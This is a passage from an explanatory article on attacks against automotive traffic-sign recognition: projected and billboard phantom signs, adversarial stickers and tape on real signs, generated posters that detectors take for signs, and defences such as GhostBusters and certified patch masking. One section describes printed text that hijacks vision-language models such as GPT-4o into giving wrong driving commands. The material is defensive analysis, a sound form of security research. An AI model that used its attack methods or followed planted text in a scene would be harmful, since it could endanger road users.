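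*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes how an attacker could hide a false sign in a printed advertisement by altering the file before it goes to press, without visiting the road. Such a poster poses much the same problem as a logo that cars mistake for a sign. A map of known false detections could list the poster if it were on a fixed billboard, but not if it were on the side of a bus.

### What size and other sensors can reveal

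The billboard test used a 42-inch television with a screen about 52 cm high. The stop sign in one corner must have been much smaller than a real one, so a car could have detected the fake with the size calculation from the previous sections.

With the 1,200-pixel lens of the earlier examples, a false sign 25 cm across and 10 m away would appear 30 pixels wide, the same as a 75 cm stop sign 30 m away. If the car was travelling at 30 km/h, half a second later the false sign would be 51 pixels wide and the real one 35, a difference the software could easily measure. After only an eighth of a second, the widths would be 33 and 31 pixels, a difference close to the measurement error. The size check is therefore less reliable for phantoms that appear only briefly. A full-sized stop sign on a large roadside billboard would pass the check however long it was shown.

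Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, told WIRED that lidar would have defeated these attacks because it measures distance and does not register the picture on a billboard. His argument is convincing for the pedestrian, since lidar would measure flat road where the camera image shows a person, but less so for the stop sign. The car still needs the camera to read signs, and the picture is on a real surface at a plausible distance. To reject the sign, the software would have to detect that the lidar data showed no separate eight-sided plate there, or no bright return from retroreflective paint. The researchers did not test any car with lidar.

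The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but they did not prevent the braking. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the camera alone can trigger a reaction. Ben Nassi told WIRED that the opposite policy is also risky, because a car that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents.

### Why more frames are a weak defence

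Requiring a sign to appear in several frames filters out accidental detections, but someone who displays a false sign on purpose can leave it up long enough to pass this check. At 25 frames a second, even an eighth of a second contains three frames, which is enough for the three-frame rule described at the start.

A carmaker could require a detection to persist for more frames before the car brakes, but each extra frame uses up braking distance. Suppose a real pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car brakes at 7 m/s². The car stops with 11 m to spare if it brakes at once and 4 m to spare if it waits half a second for confirmation. If it waits a full second, it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. A rule strict enough to filter out a half-second phantom would use up most of the 11 m margin, and a phantom that lasted one second would still get through.

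A car has more time to check a stop sign. Braking gently from 50 km/h, at 3 m/s², it needs 32 m to stop. If it detects the sign 60 m away, it can watch for two seconds before it has to brake, and by then a false sign shown for half a second has disappeared. The software then has to distinguish a sign that has vanished from one hidden by a lorry, which the car has good reason to remember. It can do this by checking whether the wall or screen where the sign appeared is still in full view. If it is, nothing is hiding the sign. This check works only against false signs that are shown briefly, and it can mistake a genuine electronic sign that goes blank for a false one.

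### GhostBusters

To avoid a long wait, Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, a detector that uses only the camera to check whether a sign looks like a physical object. An ordinary sign detector first finds a sign and cuts it out of the picture together with its surroundings. Four small neural networks then analyze different aspects of this cutout.

| Network | What it receives | What it looks for |
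|---|---|---|
| Context | the surroundings, with the sign itself blanked out | a place where a sign would normally stand |
| Surface | the sign in full colour | bricks, leaves or other textures showing through |
| Light | the brightness of each pixel | a sign that is unusually bright or unevenly lit |
| Depth | the movement of each part of the picture between frames | a sign at a different distance from its background |

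The depth network uses the same principle as the test that links a speed disc to a lorry. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a sign on a post 30 m away, and the wall behind the sign is 60 m from the car. In half a second, the sign's image grows by 30% and the wall's by 13%. If someone projects the sign onto a wall 30 m away, both grow by 30%. A real sign mounted flat on that wall would give the same result, so depth alone cannot distinguish it from a projection.

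A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision using the numerical features that each of the four networks computes internally, not just their yes-or-no answers. It can therefore learn, for example, that odd lighting matters less when the context and surface are normal. At least one of the four networks gave a different answer from the others on 90% of the images, which suggests that they respond to different clues. The team had listed seven clues but left out size, viewing angle and focus.

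The team trained and tested GhostBusters on video from a dashboard camera. The real signs came from night drives through city streets, and the phantoms came from drives past signs projected onto nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single larger network trained for the whole task also rejected no real signs but caught 97.6% of the phantoms, so it missed four times as many. The check takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, a small fraction of the time between two video frames.

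The researchers chose the detector's threshold to produce zero errors on real signs, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. If half of the test images contained real signs, zero errors in about 2,550 such images would still be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 850. The random split between training and test images may also have put near-identical frames of the same sign in both sets, which would make the test easier than detecting signs on a new road.

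The team also added GhostBusters to seven published sign detectors. On their own, these detectors accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms. For the detectors with GhostBusters added, the team reports a phantom success rate of 0.01% in one part of the paper and below 1% on average in another. "Below 1%" is the safer figure, because 0.01% is one image in 10,000 and the main test set contained fewer images than that. It is also consistent with the main test, in which GhostBusters missed 0.6% of phantoms.

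The tests did not include the billboard that stopped the Tesla. A screen is smooth and shines day and night, so two of the four networks lose some of their clues. The context network might still flag a stop sign in the middle of an advertisement as out of place. The detector would also have to learn to accept genuine electronic speed limit signs, which emit light too.

The larger problem is that real signs vastly outnumber phantoms. When the team presented its work in early 2020, it knew of no phantom attack outside research. Suppose one sign in 100,000 is a phantom and the detector wrongly rejects one real sign in 1,000. Out of 100,000 signs, it would catch the one phantom but also reject about 100 real signs. A car could limit the harm by running the detector only before it brakes hard, or by checking the map when the detector rejects a sign.

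The 2019 study had proposed a different remedy, which was to print a code on every real sign containing its type, its position and a digital signature. A car could verify the sign from one clear image, and it could detect a copy in the wrong place because the position in the code would not match its own. But the code would be hard to read from a distance. Even the smallest QR code is 21 squares across. If the camera needs two pixels for each square, the 1,200-pixel lens could read a code 20 cm wide only from less than 6 m away, far too late to stop.

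### Driving systems that read sentences

The systems described so far choose from a fixed list of signs, so they should ignore a sentence on a placard, which matches nothing on the list. A vision-language model has no such list. It takes pictures and a written question and answers in words. Developers hope its general knowledge will help cars in situations too rare to train for, but the same knowledge lets a stranger's placard influence the car's decisions.

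*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, explains why printed words can mislead CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. CLIP turns the picture and each possible caption into lists of numbers, then picks the caption whose list best matches the picture's. If a cup has a label naming another object, the picture also matches that name, and can match it better than it matches "cup". Certain parts of the network's later layers pass the printed word on to its final summary of the picture, and larger versions have the same weakness. In a benchmark of 99 vision-language models, misleading text in the scene lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

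Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether printed text can also change what a vehicle does. The name is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine. They used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, which anyone can download. A search program tried different texts and designs and kept those that most often produced the wrong command across many pictures. The attacker could query the model beforehand and knew the instructions the vehicle gives it, which would be harder to arrange with a commercial car.

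The driving test used recorded street photos instead of a moving vehicle. The researchers added a sign digitally and asked the model the questions used by DriveLM, a research driving system. In a typical scene, the car is standing at a crossing while people walk in front of it, and the correct command is to brake. For the physical test, the researchers used a small robot vehicle with a second one blocking its way, and placed a printed sign either on the obstacle or to one side.

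| Test | Model | Wrong command without a sign | Wrong command with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street photos not used to design the sign | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Street photos not used to design the sign | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Robot vehicle, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot vehicle, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robot vehicle, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% |
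| Robot vehicle, sign to one side | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 42% |

The sign clearly affected GPT-4o. On street photos, it made InternVL2.5 give the attacker's chosen command only 18 percentage points more often, and the rates with and without the sign each have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. InternVL2.5 also gave that command in a third of the photos with no sign, an error rate that would make it unfit to drive even if nobody attacked it.

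The robot test shares a weakness with the test of the stop sign on a T-shirt, because the researchers made the comparison by removing the sign altogether. A blank or irrelevant sign would have shown more clearly that the words were responsible. GPT-4o's explanations do suggest that they were. One mentions that the vehicle might hit something, then cites the sign and concludes that it is safe to move forward.

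The percentages appear to be the share of individual photos that produced wrong commands, not collision rates. A moving car would query the model repeatedly, but the answers could all be wrong in the same way, as with a logo. Burbano and colleagues found some support for this in a flight simulator, where the model's answers steered a drone. A false sign diverted the drone to the more hazardous of two roofs in 92% of runs, even though its view changed constantly.

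The researchers tested no defence, but their results rule out some simple ones. A filter for unusual colours would not be enough, because well-chosen text in plain colours still misled GPT-4o in 66% of cases in the driving test. A filter for English phrases would miss signs in Chinese and Spanish, which also worked. Ignoring all text would make the car ignore road workers' signs too. Accepting instructions only from known people is possible in a household but not on a public street.

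### Useful instructions and false ones

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures two errors, obeying misleading text and ignoring helpful text. In its example, a sign with an instruction to turn is helpful in front of a roadblock, irrelevant if it belongs to a car park, and dangerous if someone has put it up to send the car off a cliff. The words are the same in all three cases, so reading them correctly is not enough to tell the cases apart.

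The study tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main tests were 250 photo-editing cases and 100 household tasks, and driving was only a case study. The models read text well but often made little use of it in their plans. Those with better spatial perception followed misleading text more readily than helpful warnings, which is dangerous in a car. Six existing defences made the models ignore too many useful warnings.

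Chang and colleagues propose a defence that separates describing the scene from deciding what to do, and adds a neutral component that judges whether a printed instruction is reliable. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. An attack counted as successful if the plan was closer to the false instruction than to the user's request, so the 3% is not a rate of dangerous actions.

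Even if these figures held on the road, the 95% would be the bigger worry. A car that passed ten temporary instructions a day, such as detours and workers' signs, could ignore one every two days, but might never encounter a malicious placard.

An emergency brake that measures free space and never reads text is a simpler safeguard for the worst cases. It should have blocked the false command both in the robot test, where an obstacle stood directly in front of the vehicle, and in the street scene, where people were crossing. It would not stop a car from following a false instruction into an empty but closed road. To catch that, the car has to check who is carrying the sign or has put it up, and whether they have the authority to direct traffic, as it does with a school bus or a crossing patrol.

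## Tape and stickers on real signs

Someone can alter a genuine sign with tape or stickers so that drivers still read it correctly but a car's camera does not. An adversarial sticker is one whose pattern a computer has worked out for this purpose. If it works, the car either misclassifies the sign, for example by reading a 35 as an 85, or misses it entirely.

Since 2017, researchers have tested altered signs on bare classifiers, full detectors and production cars. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a full detector must first find the sign. A production car also tracks the sign and may store it in memory. Fooling a classifier is therefore weak evidence of how a car would respond.

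### A stop sign read as a speed limit

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested two standalone classifiers they had built. One chose among 17 common US signs and was right on 91% of its test images. The other was trained on German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German stop signs, and was right on 95.7%. The team had full access to both networks, which an attacker would not have with a commercial product.

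Their method searches for the change to the sign with the lowest score, where

score(δ) = λ × size(δ) + average over i of J(f(x_i + T_i(δ)), y*)

δ is the change the stickers make, x_i is one of many pictures of the sign, and T_i turns and scales the change to match the view in that picture. The classifier is f, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. J is a penalty that grows as the classifier's probability for y* falls, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. The full version also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

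The search averages the penalty across pictures because a moving car views the sign from a different distance and angle in every frame. Suppose the penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. A sticker with p = 0.99 from close up and 0.01 from far away has an average penalty of 2.3, while one with p = 0.6 in both views has an average of 0.5, so the search selects the sticker that works fairly well in both. The pictures included real photographs from different distances and angles, because simulated distortions can miss physical effects.

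For the drive-by test, the team fixed a smartphone to a car and drove at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), filming a stop sign from about 76 m away until they had passed it. They cut the sign out of every tenth frame and gave it to a classifier. The first classifier recognised the clean stop sign in every frame. With black and white stickers on the sign, it read a 45 mph limit in 84.8% of frames, and the second classifier read a limit of 80 in 87.5%. When a printed poster replaced the sign's normal face, the first classifier read 45 in every frame.

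Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to take a majority vote over several frames before acting, but a vote would not correct errors this frequent.

In stationary tests from 15 positions up to 12 m away, one set of stickers made the classifier choose the 45 mph label every time. The choice was close at 1.5 m and an angle of 45 degrees, where the classifier gave that label a probability of 37%, against 31% for the stop sign. Stickers shaped like graffiti succeeded from ten of the 15 positions.

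The cropping also helped the attack. People cropped each sign by hand to match the pictures used to design the stickers. When the team cropped the pictures partly at random, the first classifier labeled the stop sign as the intended speed limit in 70% of cases and the second in 60%. Counting any wrong label, they misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

A person drove the car in this experiment, and the classifier had no control over it. Press accounts nevertheless often describe the experiment as an attack on a self-driving car, as MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* does in a passing mention.

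### From classifiers to detectors

The first challenge came within months, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), for which Eykholt's team had shared its data. In its summary of the exchange, *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) agrees that stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign but did not fool the best detectors of the time.

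A detector is harder to mislead than a classifier that is given an image already cropped to the sign. The detector checks many overlapping boxes of different sizes, and a confident "stop sign" result in just one of them is enough to find the sign. The stickers therefore have to work in every box that covers the sign, and from further away, where they fill only a few pixels.

The title limited its claim with the word "currently", and Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method could mislead YOLO, a widely used detector. YOLO was still a freely available research model, and they left open whether the method would work on a system whose design the attacker does not know.

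*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently misled a production car's sign recognition in real driving. The attackers had no access to the car's software. According to the paper, this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier.

### Tape on a 35 mph sign

The best-known test on a production car came from the security company McAfee in February 2020. Its researchers first repeated the academic work with a webcam and their own classifier, then tried the stickered signs on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which both used a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip. Almost at once, the stickers made the camera read a 35 mph sign (56 km/h) as 85 mph (137 km/h).

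The researchers then removed stickers to find out how few they needed. They ended with one strip of black tape about 5 cm long on the first digit, and the car's display still showed 85. The method had started with a computer search over thousands of pixels, but anyone could have stuck this tape on by chance.

The single strip of tape made the camera read 85 mph in 25 of 43 runs, or 58%, according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020). The team made 125 runs in all over four days, using various stickers. With only 43 runs for the single strip, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, but even the low end of that range would be a very high error rate for a common road sign.

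The car sped up only after the driver switched on adaptive cruise control by pulling the lever twice, which set the target speed to the limit on the display. After a misreading, this set the wrong target every time. The car then accelerated, and the driver braked at about 50 mph (80 km/h). The target speed had increased by 50 mph, but MIT Technology Review reported that both cars sped up by that amount. McAfee says its driver braked well before the car reached 85.

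If cruise control accelerates at 1.5 m/s², a car needs about 4.5 seconds to go from 35 to 50 mph and 15 seconds to go from 35 to 85. An attentive driver has plenty of time to react, and a vehicle ahead would normally limit the car's speed. If the driver did nothing, the car would end up with almost six times the kinetic energy it had at 35 mph, the street's speed limit. Pulling the lever counts as confirming the set speed, but drivers pull it to switch cruise control on and may not check the number first.

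McAfee called its own work "highly academic", and Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, quotes its research head, Steve Povolny, as saying that a real attack was improbable until cars drive themselves. McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in autumn 2019. Tesla acknowledged them and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware.

The tape did not appear to fool the one 2020 vehicle the researchers could test with Mobileye's latest camera. They describe this testing as very limited, so it shows only that this particular trick had probably stopped working on the newer camera. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, and McAfee believed that Tesla's newest models at the time did not read signs at all. But according to McAfee, over 40 million vehicles had Mobileye cameras, and older cars stay on the road for many years.

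Mobileye replied that it did not consider this an attack and that the altered sign could fool a human too. It also said that the camera was designed to assist a driver, and that self-driving cars would also rely on other sources, such as maps built from many cars' data. The second point is reasonable, although Tesla's cruise control did use the camera's reading to set the car's speed.

It is harder to judge whether drivers would also misread the sign. McAfee says that many people who saw it did not notice any alteration, but they may have either read 35 and overlooked the tape or taken the sign for a genuine 85. Neither company cites a test in which drivers read the sign aloud at normal speed. If most drivers would read 85, the tape is closer to a forged sign than to an adversarial sticker. Drivers would still have an advantage over the camera, because they would know that an 85 mph limit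 makes no sense on an ordinary street.

### Four production cars on a rooftop

The tests on real cars up to this point each involved one manufacturer's system. Wang and colleagues tested four in a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented the cars and agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them. The four come from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

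The team tried to hide signs from the car. A hiding attack leaves a sign readable to people but stops the car from detecting it, which disables sign recognition altogether. The team chose the three published methods that had hidden real signs from models other than the one used to design them: the later version of Eykholt's method, made for detectors, SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing", 2019) and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles", 2022).

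None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with advice from the original researchers. They designed each attack on two freely available detectors, then tested the printed version on the cars, whose software they could not inspect. On the models used to design them, the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the originals for Eykholt's method (60.5% against 63.5%) and FTE (98.7% against 98.8%), and more often for SIB (84.5% against 60.5%). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars, though this check did not measure how well the copies carried over to unfamiliar systems.

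The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 m from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign (40 km/h) and drove past it at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each altered sign. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

| Car and sign | Attacks tried | Attacks that hid the sign | Car remembers this sign |
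|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | no |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations of car and attack worked, or 6.7%. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar models. The gap is much too large to be explained by the slight difference in what the two averages measure, since the first counts combinations of car and attack and the second comes from tests on research models.

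The earlier results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. Eykholt's method had the lowest reported success rate on unfamiliar models, 18.9%, but it hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had fooled one unnamed production car in its original tests, but it failed in all ten combinations on the rooftop.

With only three runs, a single row of the table is weak evidence about the car in that row. An attack that really worked 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs in one case in 20, and one that worked 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks do not work on production cars in general. Wang and colleagues explain that the three runs for each sign already took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed too much over 30 runs for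 a fair comparison.

They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This looks too high, because the figure counts all sales of all five brands on the list, although the team tested only four cars, each from a different brand. A brand can use different cameras in different models, so 33.2% is closer to an upper limit than a lower one.

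Map fusion did not cause the failures, because no map contained the signs on the roof. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, including those tested, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the cars use maps to recognize signs. The cars still might, since manuals often leave out such details.

The reason Car 2 was so easy to fool is unknown. The team suggests that the manufacturer may have tuned the stop-sign function to avoid false alarms, which would make the car quicker to dismiss an odd-looking sign, or that the car uses an older network. The team reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

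### What a remembered sign changes

Wang and colleagues think that memory explains much of the difference between laboratory and rooftop results. Three of their four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even after only a brief view. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work throughout the approach, because a single lapse lets the car detect and store the sign, but an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once.

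Academic papers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works, which does not reflect the difference between hiding a sign and creating one. For example, an attack that fails in every frame of the first half of an approach and works in every frame of the second half scores 50%. Its real success rate is zero if it is meant to hide a sign, because the car has already stored the sign by the halfway point, and 100% if it is meant to create one.

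The team turned this into a formula. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v the car's speed and t the time the car needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains m = d / (v × t) separate chances to memorise it. If the attack works with the same probability f at each of them, then

chance of hiding a real sign = f^m

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the first is 3% and the second is 97%. The full version allows f to change with distance, since most attacks work better at some distances than others.

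Wang and colleagues then remeasured the three hiding attacks using printed stop signs outdoors at up to 30 m. They calculated the effect of memory for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second.

| Attack | Known model: frames | Known model: with memory | Other models: frames | Other models: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's method | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
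| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack's result depends largely on the part of the car's approach where it works least often. Eykholt's method hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 m, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, so a car would memorise the sign there. FTE worked in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 m. SIB worked in at least 56% of frames in every distance range, so it kept about half of its original score.

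The effect is reversed for false signs. SIB also has a version that makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. On the known model, the hiding version scored about three times as high as the false-sign version when success was counted by frame. With memory included, the false-sign version succeeded in 87.6% of cases and the hiding version in 45.1%. A refinement to another false-sign attack raised its frame score by 22 percentage points but added less than two points with memory included, because the simpler version already succeeded 98.2% of the time.

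Hiding attacks on other models averaged about 13%, which is much closer to the 6.7% on the cars than the original 51.6% was, and this supports the explanation. The results for individual cars support it less. All six attacks failed on Car 1, which did not remember stop signs, while the only car that any attack fooled was Car 2, which did remember them. Memory may well make it harder to hide a sign, but something else must have protected Car 1, most likely a detector that differed enough from the research models.

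The formula also treats each chance as independent, but in the rooftop tests every combination of car and attack either worked all three times or failed all three times. This suggests that a given pattern either fools a given detector or does not, and that repeated chances during one approach often have the same result. If so, the formula makes hiding a real sign look harder than it is and creating a false one look easier.

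The low speed in the rooftop test made it harder for the attacks to hide a sign, because the car had more time to detect it. At 5 mph a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 m, but at 35 mph it takes less than two. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of working each time, the formula gives a 24% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. Some of the attacks that failed might therefore do better at normal speed. The two successes are also more impressive, since the stop sign stayed hidden for the whole of a very slow approach.

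The study did not cover misreadings like the one the tape caused. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of such misreadings depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it doesn't, the result depends on the most distant reading. With the 1,200-pixel lens of the earlier examples, a 5 cm strip is only two pixels long at 30 m, so it might not change that reading. If later readings replace earlier ones, the result for a speed limit depends on the closest view, and at 10 m the strip is six pixels long. With a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternately or both at once.

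### Patches along the edge of a sign

Most stickers cover part of the number or symbol, which is where drivers look. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) leave that area alone and change only a narrow band along the edge of the sign. A network generates the band so that its colours and texture blend with the sign. People can still read the sign as usual and are less likely to notice the change.

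This work again tests classifiers on their own. The team attacked four types of network with images from a traffic-sign collection called TSRD, then photographed printed samples from different distances and angles. The highest success rate was 90%, counting any wrong answer as a success. Eykholt's 84.8% came from a stricter test, which counted only frames given the wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

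Like Eykholt's method, this one averages over different views while designing the patch. It uses four random variations at a time, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and size changes of up to 10%. A sign's size in a car's camera image varies far more than that. The classifier receives every sign resized to 128 by 128 pixels, which removes the difference in size but cannot restore lost detail. If the band takes up 5% of the sign's width, it is five pixels wide when the sign is 100 pixels wide, and about one pixel wide when the sign is 24.

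A car would also have to detect the sign before classifying it. A band along the edge might blur the outline that the detector uses and hide the sign completely, or it might have no effect on detection. Tests on classifiers cannot show which would happen, or how a car that stores earlier readings of the sign would respond if the band worked only from close up.

### Posters that only the car reads as a sign

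According to the rooftop study, false signs should work better than hidden ones on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Two members of the team had also worked on the rooftop study. The team used an image generator that draws pictures from written descriptions to produce posters that look to people like a logo or street art but that a detector takes for a traffic sign.

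The posters don't cover a real sign, so the error is a false detection. They act like restaurant logos that cars mistake for signs, but they are designed to cause the error. Unlike phantoms, they are physical objects and don't look like signs to a person. In the team's survey, 68% of people took posters from an earlier generator for ordinary traffic signs.

The team printed the posters at 60 by 60 cm and filmed them from up to 30 m away, at several angles, with a camera set up like those in Baidu's Apollo driving system. They then ran a research detector on each frame. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector reported the intended sign.

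| Light | Poster taken for a stop sign | Poster taken for a 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The overall figure was 83.3%. The two columns come from separately trained detectors, so the difference may be due to the detectors rather than the posters. The stop-sign poster also worked on six detectors that the team had not used to design it, in 64% to 100% of frames taken from straight ahead on a sunny day. The weakest result came from an older version of YOLO, which reported the sign in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 m.

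Ma and colleagues say that memory could raise even the 47.8% success rate at night to 100% in a real car. With five independent chances, the formula gives 96%. To reach 100%, the poster would have to work every time on at least one stretch of the approach. This is plausible because the failures at night were concentrated at longer distances.

They also tested production cars from two leading brands and report a 97% success rate across different positions and both types of sign. This is the opposite of the rooftop result, although both studies tested attacks on closed commercial systems. The difference fits the theory of memory, but the posters were also made with a newer method that works much better on unfamiliar detectors than the older ones did. The improvement may therefore be due as much to the posters' design as to memory. Two brands are also too few to represent the market.

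The team used a simulator to test how a self-driving system would react. The posters caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while the older attacks never caused one.

The size check that catches a large restaurant sign would not catch a 60 cm poster, which is as big as a real sign. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also put the pattern on the back of a vehicle or on clothing. The test that identifies a lorry's speed disc would detect the pattern on a moving vehicle.

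## Detecting a sign that has been tampered with

Software can detect a pattern on the back of a van by its movement, but tape on a roadside sign stays still, and the sign under it has the right size and position. The software therefore has to test its reading of the sign. Researchers have developed three ways to do this: cover parts of the image and compare the resulting readings, check whether the reading fits the rest of the scene, or run several different networks and take a vote.

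### Covering parts of the sign

A small sticker covers only a small area of the picture, so if it fools the classifier, covering that area normally restores the correct answer. The sticker's position is unknown, so the software has to try every position. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turned this idea into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the procedure to pictures with several labels, still ranks *PatchCleanser* as the best method for pictures with a single label.

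Take a stop sign with one square sticker, in the settings that Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used for traffic signs. The picture is 128 by 128 pixels and the sticker at most 20 by 20, or about 12 cm across on a 75 cm sign that fills the picture. The software has 36 square masks in a six-by-six grid, with neighbouring masks 19 pixels apart. To guarantee that at least one mask covers the whole sticker, wherever it is, the masks need a width of

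mask width = sticker width + spacing − 1

which is 20 + 19 − 1 = 38 pixels.

In the first round, the software makes 36 copies of the picture, blanks out a different square in each and classifies each one. Suppose the network classifies 35 copies as "speed limit 45" and the one where the mask covers the sticker as "stop". The software then adds each of the 36 masks in turn to the odd copy, rather than taking a majority vote, which would give "speed limit 45". The sticker is already covered, so the second mask only hides a little more of an ordinary stop sign, and all 36 answers should be "stop". If they are, the software returns "stop".

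An attacker who knows the procedure could design a sticker that also produces a false odd answer, such as "give way", in a copy where the sticker is still visible. But when the software adds the second masks to that copy, one of them covers the sticker and the answer changes to "stop". The second-round answers then disagree, so the software discards the copy. It returns the majority answer only if no odd copy passes the second round. If all 36 copies agree in the first round, as they usually do on clean pictures, the software skips the second.

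Engineers certify the result for a picture in a separate test, using a clean version whose correct label is known. They apply each mask alone and every pair of masks, which makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 versions. If the network classifies all 666 correctly, the procedure will always return the correct label for that picture with any single sticker of the assumed size or smaller, whatever its design and position. This holds even if the attacker has full access to the network. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass, so it is a lower limit on accuracy under such an attack.

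The guarantee applies only to one picture of a sign that the detector has already found. It doesn't carry over to the next frame, in which the sign looks slightly different. If the network passes the test for that sign, the guarantee covers a single 5 cm strip of tape like McAfee's, but not several stickers spread over a stop sign or a band along the whole edge.

The method can handle two stickers if it uses pairs of masks in each round, but the certificate then requires 66,711 masked versions of the image instead of 666. In tests on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one square sticker covering 2% of the pixels and 45.8% against two covering 1% each.

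### Why speed limits are hard to certify

On ImageNet, the best version of PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same type of network without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%. Speed limits are harder because they often can't be recognised with part of the sign covered, whereas a partly covered dog still can. When Saxena and colleagues combined the method with normally trained networks, it certified at most 4.8% of German traffic signs. With the smaller of their two networks, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit images. That network was wrong in 50 to 59% of cases when a single mask covered the centre, compared with about 3% when the mask was at the border.

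To fix this, they train the network on pictures with two masks and place one mask near the centre more often. The table shows the results for the larger network.

| System | Clean signs correct | Correct with a sticker | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network, no defence | 99.2% | 76.6% | none |
| Normal network with masking | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Retrained network with masking | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

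The jump from 4.8% to 60.0% overstates the advance because the normal network had never trained on partly covered signs. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that the original PatchCleanser did train its networks on partly covered images. The test also used 2,000 images with digital stickers, and the team trained each network only once.

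Training can't solve the whole problem either. A 3 and an 8 differ only on the left side, and two masks can hide most of that side of the first digit, so the network can't distinguish 35 from 85. A stop sign should be much easier to certify because it has an unusual shape, a colour and four letters. Saxena and colleagues do not give separate results for speed limits after retraining.

The defence also raises the error rate on clean signs from 0.8% to 6.3%. With the figures in the table, it would reduce the total number of errors only if more than 38% of all signs had such stickers. Even against a stronger attacker, whose stickers always fooled the undefended network and reduced the defended one to its guaranteed 60% accuracy, about 8% of signs would need stickers before the defence reduced total errors. The defence therefore makes more sense as a second check before the car accelerates to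 a much higher limit than as a replacement for the normal reading.

### The cost in computing time

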